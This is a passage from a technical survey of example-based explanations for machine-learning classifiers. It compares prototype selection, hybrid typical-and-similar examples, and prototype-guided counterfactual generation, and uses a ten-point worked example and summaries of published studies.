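A person who saw only A4 and A1 would not know that class A extends as far to the right as A5. A5 has the correct label, so a criticism need not be a mistake, but a mislabelled or damaged case can stand out in the same way. People who look at criticisms need to know that these cases are exceptions, or they will form a false picture of the class.

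MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, which is awkward when one stands for most of a class and another for its edge. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a weight of zero or more. In the formula, the weights w replace the equal shares 1/m. The program first picks the example with the highest average similarity to the data. At every later step, it calculates for each remaining candidate

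(average similarity of the candidate to the data) − Σ wⱼ k(zⱼ, candidate),

which is the part of the candidate's similarity that the present prototypes do not account for. It adds the candidate with the highest value and then adjusts all the weights to make the discrepancy as small as possible.

For class A, ProtoDash also picks A4 and then A1, but with weights of 0.46 and 0.26. A display could use these weights to show that A4 represents nearly twice as much of the class. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the examples with the smallest weights, or those farthest from the prototypes, as criticisms, so one procedure finds both prototypes and criticisms. ProtoDash's proven guarantee covers a wider range of kernels than MMD-critic's but is weaker.

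ProtoDash can choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. A hospital could select the training X-rays that best represent this month's patients, and a sudden change in the selection would show that the patients had changed. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested something similar with handwritten digits. As they changed the target data from a mixture of digits to a single digit, ProtoDash chose more examples of that digit and gave them more weight. SPOT also weights its prototypes, but it measures the difference between the prototype and target distributions by how much work it takes to move one onto the other.

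### Typical according to the model

None of these methods needs to know anything about the classifier. They can use it if the distances come from the model, and for a *random forest* such distances are easy to obtain. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sends a case through a series of questions until it reaches a leaf, where the tree votes for a class. The distance between two cases is

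1 − (number of trees in which both reach the same leaf) / (number of trees).

*Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Soloviev and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to select typical examples. Two patients may differ greatly in height, but if no tree splits on height, the difference adds nothing to the distance between them.

Suppose a forest has three trees, which test whether the first feature is below 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 respectively. A "yes" is a vote for class A. The majority vote gives exactly the rule of the ten-point example. A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 all reach the same leaves, so the distance between any two of them is 0. A5 lands in a different leaf of the first tree, so its distance from each of them is 1/3. Its distance from B1 is also 1/3.

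All five are now equally typical, and A5 is still the least typical A. A1 was at the edge of its class in raw distances, but the forest treats it exactly like A4. The result also depends on the forest's trees, not just its predictions. Another forest could reach the same ten decisions with trees that also split on the second feature. It might separate A1 and A2, whose second feature is 1, from the rest of the class, making them less typical than A4.

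Several methods can use these distances to select prototypes. An older one, which Tan and colleagues attribute to Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, picks the case with the most members of its own class among its k nearest neighbours. Tan and colleagues also require the case to be far from other classes. They consider only real training examples, not averages. To compare methods, they classify new cases by the nearest prototype and measure the accuracy, as Bien and Tibshirani do. High accuracy shows that the prototypes can classify the data well, but the forest may classify individual cases differently.

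Karolczak and Stefanowski hope for a similar distance for neural networks that process tabular data. Some image networks go further and compare each input with prototypes built into the network.

A drawback of using distances inside the model is that a person who looks at A1 and A4 sees two different cases and cannot tell why either counts as typical. If a forest uses only a few of the features, its typical patients may look quite unusual to a doctor. This could reveal a serious fault in the forest or simply confuse the doctor.

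### Unusual inputs, varied classes and long tables

The centre of a class may be a poor comparison for an unusual input, as with the handwritten 7 that has a serif. The input at (4.4, 3) is 2.60 from A4 but only 1.60 from B2, the medoid of class B. Someone who saw only these two medoids would probably take the input for a B, although the classifier labels it A. Using several prototypes per class can correct this. If A3 and A6 represent class A, the closest prototype is A6, at 1.52, which matches the classifier's decision but is only slightly closer than B2. Adding the criticism A5, at a distance of 0.4, would make the match with class A much clearer. But the program chose A5 without using the input, and another unusual input might have no criticism nearby.

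Karolczak and Stefanowski would treat a case's large distance from every prototype as a warning. But with few prototypes, many correctly classified cases would also trigger it, so the warning is useful only if the prototypes cover the usual variation within the class.

More prototypes cover more of that variety but take longer to study. If people have to look through hundreds, they lose the main advantage of typical examples, which is that someone can learn them once and use them for many decisions. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that methods with high accuracy tend to produce too many, and call for experiments on how the number affects people's speed and performance. Until someone runs them, designers have to guess how many prototypes to show. Greedy methods make this easier because they produce an ordered list in which the early prototypes usually cover the most.

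Privacy is another worry, because a typical patient may be a real person whose record everyone can see. Similar examples probably make this problem worse, since each new input can bring up different records. With a small fixed set of prototypes, a hospital could at least ask those few patients for permission. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest artificial prototypes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but these would lose the advantage of showing a real case.

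The hardest objection to typical examples concerns data in tables, the kind for which Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend them. People can take in a photograph at a glance, but they have to read a row with 500 columns one value at a time, and they forget the first values long before they reach the last. Even a perfectly chosen typical customer then helps little. Karolczak and Stefanowski accept this objection, so they favour *prototypical parts*, which are small combinations of features with limits on their values. For a model of house prices, one part might be an area of at least 250 square metres, a distance of at most 2 kilometres from the centre, and construction in 2020 or later. A person can read these three conditions as "luxury property" and check whether they make sense.

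Such a part is much easier to read than a full row, and it could reveal a suspicious combination, such as an ID number and a time of day, that would go unnoticed among 500 columns. But it looks more like a rule than an example. The buyer no longer sees an actual house, and may lose whatever people gain from looking at real cases.

There is also no general method yet for finding these parts in tables. The task is easier with images because neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. Karolczak and Stefanowski discuss several existing attempts, including one that requires users to supply positive and negative examples of every concept and another that identifies which features matter but not which values. Their own network for medical data relies on the normal ranges of laboratory tests, which most other tables do not have.

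## Choosing real examples that are both typical and similar

A nearest neighbour can be as odd as the input, and a typical example can have too little in common with the input for a comparison to teach anything. Supporters of hybrid examples try to address both problems. Suppose a program finds pneumonia in the X-ray of a small child with a curved spine. The nearest neighbour might be another child with a curved spine and only faint signs of pneumonia, so a doctor who doubts the first diagnosis has as much reason to doubt the second. The most typical case might be an adult with obvious pneumonia, but then the doctor could not easily tell which differences come from the disease and which from age. An X-ray of a child with obvious pneumonia would avoid both problems.

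Psychologists have had a similar dispute about how people categorise things. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) describes a rivalry between prototype theories, in which people compare a new thing with an abstract summary of the category, and exemplar theories, in which they compare it with remembered cases. Recent models are attempts at a compromise. This only loosely supports using hybrid examples, because someone who categorises in both ways might still learn more from one typical and one similar example than from a single hybrid.

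### Scoring both at once

The simplest way to choose a hybrid is to add each candidate's distance from the input to its distance from a typical example of the class. The table shows these sums for class A of the ten points, with the input at (4.4, 3) and the medoid A4 as the typical example.

| Candidate | Distance to the input | Distance to A4 | Sum | Mean of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.38 | 1.80 | 6.19 | 11.23 |
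| A2 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 4.12 | 5.38 |
| A3 | 3.54 | 1.00 | 4.54 | 6.78 |
| A4 | 2.60 | 0 | 2.60 | 3.38 |
| A5 | 0.40 | 2.24 | 2.64 | 2.58 |
| A6 | 1.52 | 1.08 | 2.60 | 1.74 |

The sum rules out A1, A2 and A3 but hardly separates the other three. A4 and the input are 2.60 apart, so for any point on the straight line between them, the distances to A4 and to the input add up to exactly 2.60. A5 and A6 lie almost on this line. The sum is therefore about the same for the medoid, the nearest neighbour and anything between them, so it doesn't help in choosing a hybrid.

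Squaring the distances before averaging them solves this, because one long distance then costs more than two medium ones with the same sum. A6 wins clearly, at 1.74. The general rule is to choose the member x of the class with the lowest value of

w × d(x, input)² + (1 − w) × d(x, medoid)².

The weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much similarity counts compared with typicality. At 1 the rule picks the nearest neighbour from the class, and at 0 it picks the medoid. For any weight, it picks the class member closest to the point that lies a fraction w of the way from the medoid to the input. With equal weights that point is (3.2, 2.5), and A6 is right beside it. The rule picks A4 if w is below 0.21, A6 if w is between 0.21 and 0.64, and A5 if w is above 0.64. With unsquared distances, it would pick A6 only between 0.500 and 0.508, so a slight change in the weight would select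 the medoid or the nearest neighbour instead.

The weight makes no difference for an input like (2, 1.9), whose nearest neighbour is the medoid itself. For other inputs the designer has to choose a weight, and the data alone do not determine the right one.

The rule also relies on there being suitable examples between the input and the medoid. If a class has two separate groups, such as 7s with and without a serif, the halfway point may fall in the gap between them. The program then returns the 7 closest to that point, which could be badly written and typical of neither group. Measuring typicality from the nearest of several prototypes, instead of from one medoid, makes this less likely.

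### The prototype nearest to the input

Some systems get a hybrid of sorts without any weighting. They choose a few prototypes for each class in advance and then show the one closest to the input. Karolczak and Stefanowski's *Alike Parts* does this, using the whole set of prototypes to give an overview of the classifier and the nearest one to explain a single decision.

The example an input gets depends heavily on the choice of prototypes. If A3 and A6, the best cover of class A, are its prototypes, the input at (4.4, 3) gets A6, as it does under the squared rule. If the prototypes are A4 and A1, the pair that MMD-critic picked, it gets A4. The number of prototypes has much the same effect as the weight w. With one prototype per class, every input in the class gets the same example, while if every training example is a prototype, the nearest prototype is the nearest neighbour. The cover that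 Bien and Tibshirani tuned for accuracy on handwritten digits kept almost half of the training images, so an input's nearest prototype would often be a close neighbour.

The word "prototype" can hide this difference. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies it to a training record close to the input, to the centre of the cluster that contains the input, and even to an artificial record. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a demonstration of AI Explainability 360, a toolkit from IBM, in which a loan officer sees earlier customers whose profiles are similar to the applicant's and whose repayment records match the model's prediction. ProtoDash selects these customers. The paper *AI Explainability 360* (2021) also uses the word loosely, calling them "similar applicants (i.e. prototypes)".

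Whether such customers are typical depends on which data ProtoDash has to represent. If the target is a whole class, it favours customers in crowded regions of that class. If the target is the single applicant, a candidate's average similarity to the target data is its similarity to that applicant, so ProtoDash picks the nearest neighbour first, and the loan officer sees a similar example presented as a typical one. For the input at (4.4, 3) and candidates from class A, with the same kernel as before, ProtoDash would pick A5 and stop, because no other candidate could get a positive weight.

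A prototype that is only moderately close to the input differs from it in many ways, so *Alike Parts* tries to direct people to the features worth comparing. It first scores how much each feature counted towards the classifier's prediction, for both the input and the prototype. It then multiplies the two scores for each feature and marks the features whose product is above average. It can also mark a fixed number of features, such as the square root of the total, choosing those with the highest products.

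This procedure compares the importance of the features but not their values. In the ten-point example, the classifier uses only the first feature, so the program would mark that feature for the input and A4, although its value is 4.4 in one and 2 in the other. The mark is still useful because it shows that the second feature can be ignored, but the word "alike" is misleading. Karolczak and Stefanowski also consider replacing the product with one minus the difference between the two importance scores. That seems worse, because a feature that matters in neither case would then get the highest possible value.

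### Prototypes of the other classes

A prototype of the predicted class shows only the evidence for that class. In *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) propose a fuller display for a prototype-based image classifier. The network turns an image into a short list of numbers, measures the squared distance from this list to a prototype of each class, and gives the highest probability to the class with the closest prototype. It learns a bell-shaped distribution of prototypes for each class rather than a single fixed prototype, draws many prototypes from each distribution, and averages the resulting predictions.

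The prototypes drawn for each class vary, and Vadillo and colleagues use them differently depending on their distance from the input. The closest prototypes of the predicted class are the best candidates to justify the prediction. The closest prototypes of the other classes are counterarguments that help explain why an input is ambiguous. The farthest prototypes of the predicted class show other forms the class can take. One display of handwritten digits shows the four closest prototypes and the farthest one for each of the four most likely classes.

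These prototypes are artificial images that the network decodes from numbers, but the same layout works with real examples. If A3 and A6 are the prototypes of class A and B2 is the prototype of class B, the explanation for the input at (4.4, 3) would show A6 as the justification (distance 1.52), B2 as the counterargument (distance 1.60), and A3 as another form of class A. The nearly equal distances to A6 and B2 show that the decision was close, which A6 alone would not show.

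Even the closest prototype may be far from the input. Karolczak and Stefanowski would treat this as a warning, but someone has to decide how far is too far. Vadillo and colleagues take the class whose prototypes are closest to the input on average, and calculate the share of that class's training examples that are at least as close to those prototypes as the input is. If the share is 0.99, almost all of the class's training examples fit the prototypes at least as well as the input does.

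They tested this measure by setting aside all inputs with a share above 0.99. For handwritten digits, this removed 3.0 per cent of the test images. A comparison network with fixed prototypes misclassified 23.7 per cent of the removed images but only 0.5 per cent of the rest. For pictures of clothing, it removed 9.2 per cent, and the error rates were 40.0 per cent for the removed images and 6.8 per cent for the rest. A large distance from every prototype is therefore a warning sign, at least on simple images like these, though most of the removed images were still classified correctly. A display of nearest prototypes could use this measure to warn people when the example shown is typical but not similar.

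### When an odd example is the right one

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) found in *AIDE* that odd training examples are the best explanations for some inputs, although the case for hybrids assumes that such examples explain badly. Their method starts from influential examples, the training examples whose removal would most change the model's error on the input. A common problem is that the same few influential examples turn up for almost every input. Many of these are *class outliers*, which have the wrong label or do not clearly belong to any class. They influence many predictions because they help determine where the decision boundary lies.

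RelatIF, an earlier method, pushes down examples that are influential everywhere. AIDE keeps an outlier if it resembles the input. The program first estimates the influence of every training example on the input's prediction and discards all but the extreme values, those more than three interquartile ranges beyond the upper or lower quartile. It splits the rest into four groups, according to whether an example supports or opposes the prediction and whether its label matches the predicted class. From each group it builds a small set that makes the following total as large as possible:

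Σ (α × size of influence + β × similarity to the input) + γ × diversity.

The sum runs over the examples in the set. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of two cases, and diversity is one minus the average similarity between members of the set. Nematov and colleagues report weights of α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Similarity therefore has a large weight, and an outlier that looks nothing like the input is unlikely to be chosen.

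One input that AIDE explained was a text message joking about thousands of old ladies with tattoos in forty years' time. The classifier called it spam, which matched its label in the data. This looks baffling next to a typical spam message, which advertises something. AIDE found other jokes and sayings in the training data that were also labelled spam. Each is a poor example of spam, but together they show that whoever labelled the messages probably counted sayings as spam.

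To check this ability, Nematov and colleagues planted labelling rules in the data. In one test they added 110 French messages to an English collection, labelled 88 of them as spam, and then explained predictions for new French messages. Of the examples AIDE gave as support, 99 per cent were French spam, and of those it gave as opposition, 90 per cent were French messages that broke the rule. The figures for RelatIF were 59 and 25 per cent, because it discards the examples that reveal the rule. Plain influence scores did almost as well as AIDE in this test, at 93 and 91 per cent, but much worse on a rule about short messages with a question mark, at 52 and 74 per cent compared with AIDE's 88 and 80.

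AIDE is not a hybrid method, because its score doesn't reward typicality. A hybrid rule would have favoured messages nearer the centre of the spam class than the joke, and probably missed the other jokes. The curved spine in the child's X-ray was a distraction, so it made sense to look for a clearer case, but the joke's oddity was the reason for the decision. Distance to a medoid can't be used to distinguish these situations, so a hybrid rule will sometimes leave out the evidence a person needs.

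AIDE shows two groups of examples if the user believes the prediction is correct, a different two if they believe it is ambiguous, and all four if they believe it is wrong. Users who want to find out whether a prediction is wrong cannot choose between these displays, and the display for a correct prediction leaves out all the opposing examples. Of 33 volunteers who rated the method, 88 per cent of those with more machine-learning experience and 80 per cent of the others gave its overall effectiveness a good mark. They saw no other method, so these ratings do not show that AIDE's examples are better than plain neighbours or prototypes.

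### Showing both kinds side by side

A designer can also avoid this compromise by showing typical examples and similar examples together. The demonstration program in *Explaining Image Classifications with Near Misses, Near Hits and Prototypes* (Herchenbach, Müller and colleagues, 2022) shows prototypes of the classes, *near hits* (the closest training examples from the predicted class) and near misses. For the input at (4.4, 3), the display would contain A4 as a prototype, A5 as the near hit and B1 as the near miss.

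One of their datasets contained pictures of cast metal parts from industrial quality control, some of them defective. When the program measured distances inside the classifier, the three prototypes for "defective" showed a blowhole, an abrasion and a scratch, which are the three main kinds of defect. An inspector could use these to learn what counts as a defect, and then use the near hit and the near miss to judge a particular part. Herchenbach and colleagues propose that the combination is especially helpful to experts in visual fields, but they did not test it with such experts.

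Such a display does not hide how odd the input is or how close the decision was, and nobody has to set a weight. But the person has more to look at and must work out what each example is for. This takes little effort with photographs of metal parts but a lot with long rows of data, so a single hybrid example is more attractive there.

A hybrid can also link the typical and similar examples in a mixed display. A4 and A5 are 2.24 apart, and a person who sees only these two may wonder why they belong to the same class. A6 lies between them. If a program runs the squared rule with w rising from 0 to 1 and shows each winner in turn, the person sees A4, then A6, then A5, moving from a typical A to one near the input. The designer would also not have to choose a single weight, though the series gets longer as the data get denser.

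### Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection* (FGNS) comes closest to the hybrid idea in its stated aims. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) aim to select neighbours that represent their class well and are still relevant to the input. They designed the method for people who do not know the subject and tested it on handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that few English speakers can read.

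Nearest neighbours can mislead people who do not know the script. When a network puts a digit in the wrong class, the digit's nearest neighbours in that class are the members that look most like it, so these people have no reason to doubt the classification. Clear members of the class would make the mismatch visible.

FGNS works in six steps, the first five of which a program can complete before any input arrives:

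1. For each training image, LIME finds the patches that matter most to the network's prediction. LIME is a widely used method that hides random combinations of patches, here 500 per image, and measures how the output changes.
2. For each class, the program combines the results from 1,000 images and keeps the patches that turn up often or in nearly the same place.
3. SAGE, a method that measures importance across many cases, checks these patches. The program neutralises each patch and measures how much the network's confidence changes over the class. It drops the patches that make little difference.
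4. To avoid repetition, the program sorts the remaining patches into seven clusters by shape, keeps the most important patch from each cluster, and removes any that overlap almost completely.
5. The program builds a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all the class's training images.
6. For an input with predicted class c, the program compares training images of class c with the prototype, but only inside the selected patches. It shows the three images with the lowest loss.

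The loss for a candidate image N is

L = ρ × Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where P is the prototype of class c, each Mᵢ is a mask with the value 1 inside a patch and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The loss is therefore the squared difference between the candidate and the prototype in the parts of the image that matter for the class. Ford and Keane set ρ to 1 and describe it as a weighting, but it multiplies the whole sum, so no positive value could change the order of the candidates.

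The prototype in step 5 is a pixel-by-pixel median of the class rather than a real image, so a pixel is bright only if it is bright in at least about half of the class. This gives a clean picture when everyone writes a digit roughly the same way. If a minority writes it differently, as with the 7s that have a serif, their version does not appear in the prototype. Ford and Keane used clean, centred digits, and they warn that the prototypes and patches may work less well on natural photographs.

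### Is FGNS a hybrid?

The loss does not include the input, so the input affects the result only through its predicted class, unless an earlier step has already limited the candidates to images that resemble it. Ford and Keane say in one place that FGNS ranks all the training images in the predicted class, and in another that it reorders neighbours already retrieved by COLE-HP, the method that compares contributions. They do not say how many neighbours to retrieve.

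On the first account, FGNS selects only typical examples and gives every input with the same predicted class the same three images. On the second account, it is a two-stage hybrid that first filters images by similarity and then chooses among the remaining ones by typicality.

In the ten-point example, the median of class A is (2, 2), which is also the position of A4. The classifier uses only the first feature, so the mask covers only that feature and the loss is (x₁ − 2)². The loss is 0 for A2 and A4, 1 for A3 and A6, 2.25 for A1 and 4 for A5. For simplicity, suppose the program retrieves neighbours by plain distance.

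| Candidates for the input at (4.4, 3) | Best example | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| The two nearest As | A6 | – |
| The three nearest As | A4 | A4, A6, A5 |
| The four nearest As | A2 or A4 | A2, A4, A6 |
| All six As | A2 or A4 | A2, A4 and either A3 or A6 |

With two candidates and one example to show, FGNS selects A6, the same hybrid as the squared rule. With three candidates and three examples to show, it only reorders the nearest neighbours. With all six candidates, it ignores the input. The number of candidates controls the balance between typicality and similarity, as the weight w does, so describing FGNS as a hybrid is of little use without giving that number.

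Ford and Keane measured the distances on 50 correctly and 50 wrongly classified digits, with three examples for each. They compared these examples with the neighbours that COLE-HP selects. The last row below is the sum of their two averages.

| Average distance | FGNS | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| From the example to the input | 6.87 | 4.92 |
| From the example to the class prototype | 4.14 | 5.55 |
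| Sum | 11.01 | 10.47 |

FGNS's examples are clearly more typical and vary less in their distance from the prototype. But they lose more in similarity (1.95) than they gain in typicality (1.41), so the ordinary neighbours are slightly better hybrids by the simple sum of distances. FGNS's examples are better hybrids only if the distance to the input has a weight below 0.42. One would expect the two differences from a method that selects typical examples, but a two-stage method with many candidates could also produce them.

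Counting the different images among FGNS's 300 selections for the 100 test digits would show whether it ranks the whole class. If it does, there can be at most three different images per class, whereas a method that takes account of the input would normally select many more. Ford and Keane do not report this count, which affects how to interpret their user study. People who could not read Kannada spotted more of the network's errors with FGNS than with nearest neighbours, but if everyone saw the same three images for each class, this advantage came from typical examples.

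FGNS could become a clear hybrid with a small change. Its masks already mark the parts of an image that matter for the class, so a program could search for an example that matches the prototype inside the masks and the input outside them. For the child's X-ray, it would search for a patient who has obvious signs of pneumonia in the lungs but otherwise resembles the child. Among the ten points, it would search for a first feature of 2, like the median of class A, and a second feature of 3, like the input. None of the six As has both values, and the closest, A4, differs from the input in the second feature as much as before.

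## Generating examples that are both typical and similar

A hospital may have no X-ray of a small child with a curved spine and obvious pneumonia. No scoring rule can solve this, because a program that selects examples can only choose from the cases it has. The alternative is to generate the missing example. This is most useful for unusual inputs, because the training data are less likely to contain a clear case that resembles them.

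### Averaging the input and a prototype

The squared rule for selecting real hybrids can also generate them. With q for the input, p for the prototype and w for the weight on similarity, it looks for the example x with the lowest value of

w‖x − q‖² + (1 − w)‖x − p‖².

If x can be any point in the space, and not just a training example, we can find the best one by setting the derivative to zero:

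2w(x − q) + 2(1 − w)(x − p) = 0, so x = wq + (1 − w)p.

The best example is therefore the weighted average of the input and the prototype. For the input at (4.4, 3), the medoid A4 at (2, 2) and equal weights, this average is (3.2, 2.5), which scores 1.69. The best real example, A6, scores 1.74, so generating an example barely improves the score here. But if A6 were missing from the data, the best real example would be A5, with a score of 2.58, while the generated example would still score 1.69.

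This calculation doesn't use the classifier, so the average can fall in the wrong class. The average of two As is always an A in this dataset, but if a class has two separate groups, the point halfway between them may belong to another class. The same problem arises when the prototype comes from another class. For the prototype B2 at (6, 3), the average has a first feature of 6 − 1.6w. If w is above 0.94, the classifier still labels the average an A, so it cannot serve as an example of class B.

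### Why programs don't average pixels

Averaging two examples works well for blood sugar but badly for pixels. If one picture shows a handwritten 1 leaning left and another shows a 1 leaning right, an example between them should be an upright 1. Their pixel average is instead a grey X, because each stroke remains at half its brightness. Averaging a child's X-ray with an adult's would similarly show two faint ribcages, one inside the other.

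Programs get around this by using a *generative model*, a network trained to produce realistic data. One kind, the *autoencoder*, consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. If one of these numbers represents slant, averaging the lists for the two 1s and decoding the result gives an upright 1. Another kind, the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, also has two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

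The space of these short lists is the model's *latent space*. A program can move from one image towards another in this space and decode each step into a picture. The steps usually look like images of the same kind, but some may not be good examples of a class. If few training images lie near a step, the decoder has had little training on that part of the space, and its picture may be unreliable.

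### Three aims in one objective

A method that generates hybrids has to satisfy three demands: the classifier must assign the example to the target class, and the example must be near both the input and the typical region of that class. We can write this as a quantity to minimise:

a × (penalty for not being classified as the target class) + b × (distance to the input)² + c × (distance to the typical region)².

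The result depends on the three weights. If a is much larger than the other two and the penalty falls as the classifier becomes more confident, the program looks for the point where the classifier is most confident. In the ten-point example, the probability of class A keeps rising towards the left, so the program might end up at (−50, 3), where the classifier is almost certain but there are no data. An image found this way may be unrecognisable to a person.

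If b dominates and the target is the predicted class, the program returns the input. If the target is another class, it returns the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, such as (4.5, 3). In a photograph, this change can be too small to see. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers make such images on purpose.

If c dominates, the program returns the prototype, whatever the input.

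The choice of target class matters as much as the weights. An example of the predicted class shows a clearer case similar to the input, while an example of another class shows how the input would have to differ to be a good member of that class. Most research on generation concerns examples of another class, as part of work on counterfactual examples.

### Counterfactuals guided by prototypes

Suppose a program values a house at less than £500,000, and the owner asks what would have to change. An ordinary counterfactual method might only add bedrooms until the valuation passes £500,000. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, object that houses worth more than that are also larger, so the result does not resemble them. They therefore move the counterfactual towards a prototype of its new class.

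Let x₀ be the input and δ the change to it, so that the new example is x = x₀ + δ. The program looks for the change with the lowest value of

c × L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + L_AE + L_proto.

- **L_pred** is the probability of the original class minus the highest probability of any other class. It pushes the example out of the original class. The term has a lower limit of −κ, which was 0 in the experiments, so it has no further effect once another class draws level.
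- **β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²** keeps the example close to the input. The first part adds up the absolute changes and the second their squares. The first part also sets very small changes to exactly zero, so fewer features differ from the input.
- **L_AE** is γ‖x − AE(x)‖², where AE(x) is the example after an autoencoder has compressed and rebuilt it. An autoencoder trained on the whole dataset rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so this term penalises them. It takes no account of class: a 5 with a few altered pixels can pass easily, even if the classifier now calls it a 3.
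- **L_proto** is θ‖ENC(x) − proto‖², the squared distance in latent space between the example and the prototype of the new class.

To build the prototype, the program first runs the classifier on a sample of the training data and groups the cases by predicted class. It then encodes them and, for each class, averages the K encodings nearest to the input:

proto = (1/K) Σ ENC(xₖ).

The new class is the one whose prototype is closest to the input.

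This prototype depends on the input, unlike a medoid. If we use the raw features of the ten points instead of an encoder, the prototype of class B for the input at (4.4, 3) is B1 when K is 1, (5.5, 3) when K is 2, and (6, 3.25), the average of the whole class, when K is 4. So K also controls the balance between similarity and typicality. On handwritten digits, the counterfactuals at first became more characteristic of their new class as K increased, because the prototype moved away from the boundary. They became less characteristic when K was large enough to include the whole class, which contains digits that resemble several other classes.

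If no encoder is available, the program uses the k-th nearest training example of the other class as the prototype and measures distances between the original features. The generated example is still not a real case.

Van Looveren and Klaise tested six versions of the objective on handwritten digits, with 1,500 counterfactuals for each. To measure whether a new image resembled its new class, they trained an autoencoder on each digit. They divided the error of the new digit's autoencoder by the error of the original digit's autoencoder, so a lower ratio is better. The table shows four versions.

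| Terms besides closeness to the input | Average ratio | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1.56 | 13.1 seconds |
| Classifier and autoencoder | 1.36 | 8.4 seconds |
| Classifier and prototype | 1.16 | 3.1 seconds |
| Prototype only | 1.10 | 1.9 seconds |

The prototype clearly made the images better and the search faster. But every average is above 1, which suggests that many of the new images still looked more like the original digit. One reason may be that the prototype only guides the search. At the end, the program returns the version with the smallest change among all those that the classifier puts in another class.

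The method also worked on a table of breast cell measurements. With the prototype, the ratio fell from 2.07 to 0.94, and the program tended to change related values together, such as the average and largest radius of the cells. In the house example, bedrooms and floor space should likewise rise together.

### Replacing what is unusual

People who imagine how an accident might have been avoided tend to undo whatever was out of the ordinary. If a man died in a crash on an unusual route home, they think he might have lived if he had taken his normal one. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) bases a method, *PIECE*, on this tendency. *PIECE* finds the features of an input that would be unusual in the target class and replaces them with normal ones.

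PIECE needs the classifier and a GAN trained on the same data. It works as follows:

1. The program searches for a list of numbers from which the GAN produces an image very close to the input.
2. It picks the target class. If the classifier was wrong, this is the correct class. If the classifier was right, the program alters the image so as to move it away from the predicted class, and takes the first other class it enters.
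3. It collects all training images that the classifier assigns to the target class. For each unit in the last hidden layer, it works out how often the unit is active for these images and how its positive values are distributed.
4. It marks a unit's value for the input as exceptional if its probability in the target class is below 5 per cent. A unit may be silent when it is nearly always active for that class, active when it is nearly always silent, or unusually weak or strong.
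5. It replaces exceptional values with the average for the target class, starting with the least probable. It does so only where the change should raise the score of the target class.
6. It searches for a GAN image that produces these new values in the classifier, and shows that image.

We can apply the middle steps to the ten points, using the two features in place of hidden units and B as the target class. The first features of class B are 5, 6, 6 and 7. If we fit a normal distribution to them, a value as low as the input's 4.4 has a probability of about 1 per cent, so we treat it as exceptional and replace it with 6. The input's second feature, 3, is normal for class B, so we keep it. The result is (6, 3), the position of B2.

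PIECE has no term for distance to the input, so its examples resemble the input only because it leaves ordinary features unchanged. This is a sensible way to make a hybrid when the input has few exceptional features, and there is no weight to set. But if almost all of the input's features are exceptional, the result will be close to an average member of the target class.

Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with four other methods, including Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype guidance, on 163 handwritten digits. PIECE's counterfactuals were much closer to real data, with an average distance of 0.41 to the nearest training image in the classifier's last hidden layer, compared with about 1 for each of the other methods. When Kenny and Keane switched off random parts of the classifier, its average confidence in the new class was 0.99 for PIECE's counterfactuals and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the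 rest. Prototype guidance did no better on either measure than a simple search for the nearest boundary, and it found no counterfactual for 20 of the digits. PIECE's lead was smaller on colour photographs.

These measures mostly reflect typicality. Kenny and Keane did not report how far the counterfactuals were from their inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether PIECE makes good hybrids or just good members of the new class. It also involved no human judges.

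### What people draw

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to make the examples themselves. They showed the students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, together with the network's answer and the correct one. The students used an on-screen pen and eraser to change each digit so that the network would label it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest changes they could. Four programs, including Van Looveren and Klaise's, then generated counterfactuals for the same digits.

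The students, even those told to change as little as possible, changed the images more than three of the programs did. The exception was Revise, which searches for a counterfactual in an autoencoder's latent space. Its changes were larger than the students' by one measure of distance and about the same by another.

The students' digits were also more typical of the correct class. Delaney and colleagues used MMD-critic to find prototypes and measured similarity by whether two images would change the network in the same way during training. On this measure, the students' digits were closer to the prototypes than any program's digits were. The network's average confidence in the students' digits was 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the programs' digits. A smaller trial, in which five people edited 30 quick sketches, had similar results. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom,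 people added rotor blades, while the programs made changes that were hard to see.

On one measure, the students' digits scored about the same as one program's. Delaney and colleagues also trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the 50 edited digits and compared its accuracy with that of one built on 50 real prototypes. The students' digits achieved 50.1 per cent of that accuracy and Van Looveren and Klaise's 49.3 per cent.

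The comparison used one image for each digit, the average of all 42 students' edits. This image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so the students' actual changes were, on average, at least as large as reported. But averaging also removes individual quirks, which may make the image look more typical than most of the drawings were.

The tools and the task matter too. People can easily draw a rotor blade with a pen, but hardly anyone would think of altering a few scattered pixels or know which ones to alter. The students were also trying to correct the program rather than explain its mistake to another person. The study is good evidence that people make a counterfactual by moving an image towards a clear member of the new class, but it does not show that they learn more from such an image when someone else has made it.

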